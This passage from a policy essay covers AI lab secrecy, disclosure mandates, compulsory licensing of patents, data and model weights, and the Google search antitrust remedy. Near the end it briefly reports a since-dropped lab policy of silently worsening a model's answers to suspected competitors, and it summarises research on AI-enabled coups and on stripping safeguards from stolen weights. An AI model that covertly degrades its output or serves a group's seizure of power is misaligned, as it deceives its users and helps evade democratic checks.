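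Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, requested the unredacted report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, calling the material highly commercially sensitive and accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

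Byrne's argument is stronger. A parliamentary committee does not train models, so Anthropic's argument applies to it only if the report would leak. Committees have many members and staff, so a leak is a real risk, but Anthropic already accepts a similar risk with METR. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that companies should not decide for themselves what to disclose, because they can also use trade secret claims to hide embarrassing information. In METR's case, Anthropic both supplied the information and decided what METR could publish. A regulator or judge who could read the redacted passages and overrule the company would be a better check, and would not require publishing real secrets.

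### What early patent publication did

None of these rules makes a closed lab publish its training methods. The case for requiring this rests partly on evidence from patents, where governments have long compelled publication.

Until 2000 the US patent office disclosed an application only when it granted the patent, while Europe published applications after 18 months. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 applied the 18-month rule to most US applications filed from 29 November 2000, which brought publication forward by about two years for most US patents. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu (2023) used the change to measure the effects of earlier disclosure. They compared the US patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the change did not affect, so that a general rise in citations or a boom in some field would not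 distort the result.

After the change, US patents received more citations from later patents, and received them sooner, which suggests that ideas were spreading faster. Hegde and colleagues also found signs of less duplicated work. Very similar patents overlapped less, and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which fits inventors learning earlier that someone else had got there first. The change affected companies more in fields where patents took longer to be granted, because the old rule had hidden their rivals' inventions for longer. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure to the change raised their research spending by 4%.

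The comparison probably misses some of the benefit of publishing inventions that nobody could read before, because an invention with a European twin was already open to anyone who looked in the European files. It also relies on citations, which have the problems described earlier. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, by Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger (2021), avoids the first limitation by studying the opening of patent libraries across the United States between 1975 and 1997, when inventors could not read patents online. Local patenting rose by 8 to 20% compared with similar regions.

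Labs that hide their methods probably duplicate a lot of work. If five labs each spend $20 million on the same 40 experiments, together they spend $80 million more than if one lab had run them and published the results. Failed experiments are especially valuable to publish, because rivals can't learn about them from a finished model.

But a patent applicant may get a patent in return for publishing, and may even collect royalties for use between publication and grant. An applicant who dislikes those terms can keep the invention secret. A lab forced to publish its training recipe would have no such choice, and it would have little hope of royalties because a rival's training method is hard to detect. The 4% rise in research spending is good evidence that disclosure combined with legal protection does not discourage research, but much weaker evidence about the effect of disclosure alone.

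### How long to wait

A delay before publication would reduce the harm to incentives. Suppose a secret leaks at a constant rate and lasts L months on average without any rule, and the law requires publication after D months. The rule then cuts off this share of the secret's expected life:

share lost = e^(−D/L)

| Required publication | Secret lasts 4 months on average | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
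| At once | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After 6 months | 22% | 61% | 85% |
| After 18 months | 1% | 22% | 61% |

The same percentages show how much sooner followers learn the method, on average. A long delay therefore protects the leader to the same extent that it keeps everyone else from benefiting.

A disclosure rule with patent law's 18-month delay would have almost no effect on methods that rivals match in about four months, the usual lag of open-weight models. It would matter for methods that stay hidden for years. Nobody outside the leading labs knows how many such methods they have. If they have several, the rule could speed up diffusion a good deal without removing much of the reward for ordinary improvements. If they have none, it would be harmless but nearly useless.

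Each lab would also gain from reading the others' methods, which would offset part of its loss, though the leader would gain least. An American rule would let Chinese developers read what Anthropic and OpenAI published without having to publish anything in return. Some of them, notably DeepSeek, already publish more than the American leaders do, but they could stop.

### Dangerous knowledge and the Constitution

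Delaying publication does much less to address the safety concern. A method for making a model better at breaking into computers is still dangerous after 18 months, perhaps more so if chips are cheaper by then. Anthropic cites malicious actors, along with commercial sensitivity, as a reason for showing evaluators things it will not publish. A publication rule would need an exception for dangerous methods, and labs would have an incentive to stretch that exception. Many general techniques, such as better ways of grading a model's attempts at a task, improve a model at both harmless work and hacking.

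Someone independent would therefore have to decide what the exception covers. The EU's AI Office could do this for models sold in Europe, because it can already demand the confidential file. But it would need specialists who understand frontier training, and labs pay them far more than governments do.

A rule requiring labs to disclose their methods would also be harder to defend in a US court than AB 2013. xAI struggled to show that a summary of its data would reveal a trade secret, but a lab could easily show this for its full recipe. Under *Monsanto*, the government could argue that a lab that releases a new model after Congress passes the rule has accepted its terms. But under *Philip Morris*, a judge might find that disclosing the recipe is too much to require in exchange for permission to sell the model. The government could reduce this risk by offering benefits such as subsidies or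 government contracts to labs that agree to publish.

Disclosure to an auditor or regulator avoids most of these problems, because the information stays secret as long as the official keeps it confidential. It can reveal that a company's public statements are too reassuring, as METR's work did, but it does not help start-ups catch up.

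## Compulsory licensing of patents, data and models

A government that wants start-ups to catch up could go further than requiring disclosure and grant compulsory licences, which let others use a protected work or invention without the owner's consent, usually for payment.

Every compulsory licence needs a trigger, a scope, a price and a duration. The US Congress created one for music in 1909. Once a song's owner had allowed one recording, anyone could make another for two cents a copy until the copyright expired. Congress left the price at two cents until 1978, by which time consumer prices had risen about sevenfold.

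The effect of a compulsory licence depends on what the recipient needs. Anyone can read a patent, so the recipient needs only protection from a lawsuit. A developer who wants to train on a newspaper needs permission to copy it, and may also need the files if they are behind a paywall. The weights and training recipe of a closed model are secret, so permission to use them is useless unless the owner also hands them over.

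### When a government may license a patent

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, permits compulsory patent licences under Article 31. The would-be user must first try to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms, unless there is an emergency or the use is public and non-commercial. The compulsory licence must be non-exclusive and mainly serve the domestic market. The owner must receive adequate payment and be able to challenge the licence before a court or similar body. A government that is correcting anticompetitive conduct may waive the prior negotiation and the domestic-market limit.

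Article 31 is stricter for computer chips. A government may license chip patents only for public non-commercial use or to correct anticompetitive conduct. A country therefore could not license Nvidia's patents to a commercial rival merely because domestic AI developers were short of computing power.

The United States has no general compulsory licence for patents, but a federal statute lets the government and its authorised contractors use any patented invention. The owner can only sue for compensation. The statute could cover a contractor using Google's Transformer patents to train a model for the Pentagon, but not a start-up selling a chatbot to the public. Courts can have a similar effect when they award damages but refuse to ban the infringing product, as they often have since *eBay*.

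In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that lets the European Commission grant a compulsory patent licence covering the whole bloc. The Commission can grant one only if the EU has declared a crisis or emergency under certain other laws and voluntary agreements have failed. The regulation is meant for crises such as vaccine shortages, and a few companies' lead in AI would not trigger it.

### German dyes and American telephones

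The best evidence on compulsory patent licences comes from the First World War, when the United States seized German-owned patents. American companies could license them from 1919. Moser and Voena's *Compulsory Licensing* (2012) compares narrow fields of chemistry in which companies licensed German patents with fields in which they did not, before and after licensing began.

Suppose American inventors' patents rise from 10 to 16 a year in a licensed field and from 10 to 14 in an unlicensed one. The method attributes two of the six extra patents to licensing, because the other four would probably have come anyway. Across nearly 130,000 chemical inventions, Moser and Voena estimated that licensing increased American invention by 20%. Companies might have chosen to license patents in fields where they already expected to do well, so Moser and Voena also ran the comparison using all the seized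 patents, licensed or not.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser examined whether compulsory licensing discourages patent owners from inventing. They found 28% more German invention in fields where the United States had licensed German patents. They thought these fields had been weaker to begin with, which would mean the true effect was larger. But the seizure was a one-off wartime event, so it is weak evidence of how companies would behave if they expected to lose control of every future invention.

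The second case is the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. To settle an antitrust suit in 1956, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares how much later inventors built on Bell's patents and on similar patents from other owners. The 2017 working paper estimated that the settlement increased innovation building on Bell's patents by 17%, mainly from young and small companies. The published version adds that the lasting gains came only in markets outside telecommunications.

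A likely reason is that Bell's telephone companies kept buying equipment from Bell's own factories. A rival could use the patents for free and still find few customers. The same could happen in AI, where a leading lab would keep its customers, computing power and staff after licensing its patents.

### Patents without the know-how

A patent license does not always give a newcomer enough information to make the product. DuPont had access to German dye patents and still hired chemists away from Bayer around 1920. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing methods. A South African team backed by the World Health Organization had to work these out itself, and in February 2022 it announced that it had made a copy of the vaccine in laboratory quantities.

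Bell licensed the transistor more generously. In 1952, companies that had paid $25,000 towards a licence could send engineers to more than a week of lectures and factory visits, and Bell gave them the methods in writing.

Moser and Voena's result probably overstates what a compulsory patent licence would do for frontier AI, because chemical companies patented many of their important inventions, while AI labs mostly keep their training methods secret. Patents on such methods are also hard to enforce. The timescales differ too, since Moser and Voena followed American chemistry until 1939, whereas open-weight models trail the leading models by months.

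A compulsory patent licence would be more useful as insurance. If Google's Transformer patents passed before 2038 to an owner that wanted to stop developers from using the method, a licence at a reasonable fee would keep it available.

### A penalty for exclusive data deals

Training data is different because the developer often already has it, or could easily get it, and needs only permission. In a ProMarket symposium on AI content deals, the copyright scholar Kristelia García proposed a "compulsory access license". Under it, a publisher could give one AI company exclusive rights for a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could use the content at a rate set by law, without the publisher's consent.

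García would set the rate somewhat below what a publisher could negotiate in a healthy market, so that publishers would rather sell to several buyers than become subject to the licence. Suppose a leading lab would pay $25 million a year for exclusive rights, while three labs, including the leader, would each pay $8 million a year for non-exclusive rights. Without the rule, the publisher earns $1 million a year more by selling exclusively. With a statutory rate of $5 million, an exclusive deal would bring in $12.5 million in the first six months and then $15 million a year from the three labs. Selling to all three from the start would bring in $24 million a year.

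Under García's proposal, the regulator only has to set a price low enough to be unattractive, not find the right one. The US Copyright Royalty Board already sets rates for other compulsory licences and could set this one too.

The weak point of García's licence is its trigger, an exclusive deal. She describes the leading deals as exclusive, but most known deals do not appear to be. The licence would also miss owners who sell to nobody, such as Thomson Reuters with its headnotes, and publishers who favour one lab with early access or volume discounts without signing an exclusive deal.

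### One licence for everything

In the same symposium, Christian Peukert proposes a blanket licence to train on copyrighted web material, without waiting for exclusivity to arise. A public authority or collecting body would sell the licence to every developer, and a board would periodically review the fee. Larger AI companies would pay more, and the collecting body would pass the money to rights owners, large and small.

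Peukert also points out that data loses value as the world changes. In an experiment with news recommendations, he and his colleagues found that personalisation stopped raising click rates after a day and a half without fresh data on each user's reading. Most text loses value far more slowly, but a developer that got a licence to an archive without updates would gradually fall behind one with a live feed.

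Some organisations already sell voluntary collective licences for AI use, including the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany, of which Peukert is a member. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, pooling rights lowers the cost of negotiating, but significant hurdles remain, including that a voluntary pool covers only the owners who join it.

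The main objection to compulsory terms is that nobody knows the right price. If the board sets the fee too high, the fee creates the entry cost that compulsory terms were supposed to remove. If the fee is too low, writers subsidise AI companies, and an outdated fee can survive for decades, as the two-cent song royalty did. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, argues that publishers and developers can reach deals without a statute.

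Authors would also lose the power to refuse, and a novelist who objects to AI on principle would receive only a small payment. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* instead proposes a new exclusive right to license AI training, on the grounds that machines absorb writing far faster and more cheaply than people do. That right would let authors refuse, but a new developer would have to bargain with all of them.

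Fagan (2026) suggests a narrower approach than either, in which lawmakers would offer a standard, non-exclusive licence only where owners are likely to withdraw valuable material and bargaining cannot realistically prevent it. Ordinary fair use rules would still govern everything else.

### India's blanket licence

India has come closest to enacting a scheme like Peukert's. On 8 December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper proposing a mandatory blanket licence for AI training. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) called it probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to pay rights owners for AI training. The terms were roughly these:

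| Term | India's proposal |
|---|---|
| Trigger | None; every developer has the licence as of right |
| Scope | All copyrighted works that the developer has lawfully accessed, with no opt-out |
| Price | A share of revenue, due once the developer launches a commercial product |
| Collection | One central body, which pays owners who have registered their works |

According to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, the committee behind the paper rejected a commercial exception for text and data mining. Storyboard18 reports that the IT ministry backed the plan, while Nasscom, the technology trade body, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

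The plan has one large advantage for spreading AI capability, because copyright owners could not turn down a share of revenue from a developer that gives its weights away. A start-up releasing a free model would pay little or nothing. But the word "lawfully" limits the benefit, since the licence would not oblige a newspaper to let a developer through its paywall, or Reddit to hand over its archive.

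In *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, a response from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, Reddy (2026) argues against the proposal. The royalty would apply to global revenue, so Indian start-ups might move to Singapore or the United States. A single buyer for all Indian content would replace a market in which rival collectives could compete to get writers the best price. Nobody can say how much one work contributed to a model's answer, so owners and developers would fight over the shares in court. The money might also never reach small creators, and Reddy cites a labour welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees had piled up undistributed.

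Reddy also warns that foreign developers could leave India, just as platforms cut off news in Canada when the country made them pay publishers. The Canadian evidence is mixed, because Meta blocked news there but Google stayed and agreed to pay. India's market is also far larger than Canada's. Reddy's alternative, an exception with a machine-readable opt-out, would let start-ups train free of charge on whatever remained open, though more sites might then close off their content.

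A court ruling has since weakened the case for compulsory licensing in India. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using the news agency ANI's articles while ANI's suit continues. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports Bansal's provisional view that the training was fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. Bansal also thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training needed licences from many sources. That objection does not apply to India's plan, which would require only one licence. But the fair dealing view does weaken the case for the plan, because developers have little reason to accept a royalty for training they may already be allowed to do for free.

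The plan has stalled. The committee said in December 2025 that a second paper would follow in two months, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the paper had not appeared.

### Forcing a lab to share its model

Few people have proposed making a lab hand its weights and training recipe to a rival. A more common proposal is to treat AI as a utility. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) for tools such as rules against discriminating between customers. Such a rule would give a start-up fair access to a model's answers, while the lab would keep the weights.

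The legal basis for going further is weak in the United States, where a company may usually choose whom it deals with. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court declined to use antitrust law to police how well Verizon served rivals on its telephone network, and warned judges against imposing duties they could not reasonably supervise. A court would probably first have to find that a lab had illegally maintained a monopoly, which is hard to show while three American companies compete at the frontier.

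European law is somewhat more open to forcing companies to share secrets. In 2007 an EU court upheld an order for Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to connect their software to Windows, although Microsoft regarded the information as secret. But a company that demands access to a secret has to show that the secret is indispensable. A lab could argue that open-weight models only a few months behind its own are a substitute.

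Legislators could create a new licensing duty. Trade secrets are property under *Monsanto*, so the US government would probably have to arrange payment to the lab.

### The Google search remedy

The nearest precedent is the US government's antitrust case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. He issued his final judgment in December 2025.

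Mehta ordered Google to share parts of its search index, a database of web pages, and data on how people use search, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google must also sell its search results to rivals for a time. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) extends these remedies to makers of general-purpose AI chatbots, because Mehta did not want Google to carry its dominance into that market.

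To qualify, a competitor must first meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. Mehta also required competitors to requalify every year, because a company might collect the data and then drop its plans.

Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, stresses how much the order leaves out. A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and that share is meant to fall over the five-year licence, so competitors have to produce the remaining results themselves. Google must share data it used to train some of its ranking models, but not the models themselves. Sharma, an economist whose research a Google competitor partly funded, wants reasonably fresh data and prices based on Google's costs.

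Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing, arguing that it could threaten users' privacy and hurt advertisers (MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). In May he refused for the time being, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet judge the harm (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The government is also appealing, to stop Google from paying Apple and others a share of its search revenue. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

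The EU reached a similar result by regulation. Binding rules of July 2026 under its Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms, require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that search the web (Southern, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, 2026). Access lasts five years at cost-based prices, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). Google has appealed, saying the anonymisation is not good enough (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026).

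The American case moved too slowly to be a good model for frontier AI. The government sued in October 2020, and more than five years later Google had not shared any data. A lab's training recipe would be obsolete long before such a case ended. The remedy also does not especially favour small companies. Mehta named OpenAI among the competitors that would easily qualify, so the remedy will help one leading AI developer compete with another.

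### What a follower would need

Suppose a court did order a lab to help a follower that has a tenth of its computing power and uses methods a year old. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability threefold each year, the follower's disadvantage in its next training run is

disadvantage = (leader's computing power / follower's) × 3^(years behind in methods) = 10 × 3 = 30

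The leader's next run would be worth 30 of the follower's. Each thing the court might order changes the position differently:

| The lab hands over | What the follower can do at once | Disadvantage in its next training run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run and adapt the leader's current model | 30 times, less whatever it learns from the weights |
| Recipe | Nothing, until it has trained a model | 10 times |
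| Weights and recipe | Run and adapt the current model | 10 times |
| Weights, recipe and equal computing power | The same, for many more customers | None on paper |

Licensing a model's weights would give the quickest result. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which two servers with eight H100 chips each could hold. But the leader would soon release a better model, so to keep up, the follower would need a licence to every new model, with no natural end.

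Licensees would need people to explain the recipe. An engineer reading another lab's code would not know which settings were essential and which were left over from an abandoned experiment. A court could order the lab to teach licensees' engineers, as Bell did for its transistor licensees, but would struggle to tell whether the lab had sent its best teachers. Computing power would cost the most. If the order covered all of this, the lab would be funding and staffing its own competitor.

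The fee could in theory make up for that, but a fee based on cost, as in the Google case, works badly for research. If a lab spends $600 million on each of three projects and only one succeeds, a fee that covers the cost of the successful project leaves $1.2 billion unrecovered. Investors who expected such a fee would fund fewer risky projects.

### Should frontier capability spread at all?

Another objection to compulsory licences is that some would spread dangerous capabilities. A model that can find flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen becomes more dangerous as more people hold it, because the outcome depends on what the worst of them does with it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials, and argued that civilisation would probably not survive such a discovery without far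 stronger policing.

Forced sharing of weights also creates more places to steal them from. If each holder has a 2% chance a year of having the weights stolen, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 6% a year with three holders and 33% with twenty. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and whoever has it can remove the safeguards with further training. Having more developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure on each to skip safety tests.

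In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to the conclusion that a few private companies should therefore decide who may work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that could have silently worsened Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He also argues that safety comes from error correction rather than secrecy, and that medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could find mistakes.

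Concentrated control could itself be catastrophic. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with sole access to advanced AI might be able to seize a country. Past coups have needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. Someone with loyal AI systems that did those jobs would not need their cooperation.

Misuse by outsiders becomes more likely with every additional copy of the weights, while the risk of a takeover is greatest when one group is far ahead and falls a good deal once several independent groups have similar systems. This is a reason to prevent a monopoly, but a much weaker reason to give twenty companies the weights. Protection also depends on who the holders are, since five companies in one country that answer to the same government offer less of it than five independent companies would.

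Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more. In cybersecurity, a company with the same model as its attackers can find and fix its own flaws first if it acts quickly. In biology, defenders gain less from equal access because a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and distribute. A policy that suits one field could be disastrous in the other, but a single set of weights usually has both cyber and biological capabilities.

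Open-weight models also lower the stakes of compulsory licensing. Forcing a lab to license a model that a free one already matches would do little harm or good, so the argument concerns only the capabilities that leading labs have and open-weight models lack.

### Access without the weights

Several arrangements would give outsiders some of the benefit and let the lab, or a regulator, cut off a user who abused it:

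| Arrangement | What a follower gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to sell answers to all customers on equal terms | A strong model to build products on | Does not teach it to build a model |
| Permission to train on the answers, for a fee | A shorter lag | Can pass on dangerous skills without the safeguards |
| Experiments on the weights inside the lab's own servers | Research on how the model works | The lab sees the follower's ideas |
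| Weights for vetted companies only | The leader's current capability | One leak is permanent |

A duty to sell on equal terms would most help start-ups that make applications. It would need policing, because a lab could slow its service to a rival or secretly make the answers worse. Customers would have found it very hard to detect the Anthropic policy that Konwinski describes.

Permission to train on a model's answers would be closer to a true compulsory licence. A regulator could cancel the contract terms that stop competitors from distilling the model, set a fee, and exclude some subjects, such as hacking. The licence could cover companies that apply under their real names, which would give them a lawful alternative to fraudulent accounts. But a leading developer might respond by withholding its best models from sale, leaving everyone else further behind than before.

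The third arrangement resembles what METR's staff had at Anthropic, though their job was to evaluate rather than build. The AI policy researcher Toby Shevlane has called the general approach structured access. It suits academics who study safety, and it would address part of Konwinski's complaint that universities can no longer examine the systems their research made possible. But a commercial competitor would hesitate to run experiments where the lab could watch.

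Mehta's rules for qualified competitors could be a template for vetting companies that want to license model weights, with security standards, audits and annual renewal. But the companies best able to guard weights are mostly large, so strict vetting would exclude many of the start-ups the licence was supposed to help.

Instead of compulsory licensing, Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons with its own computing power, where leading scientists could work near the frontier without joining a closed lab. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest labs. However, it would need no court order, and the labs would keep their weights. The public would bear the cost and would have to decide which of the commons' results were too dangerous to publish.
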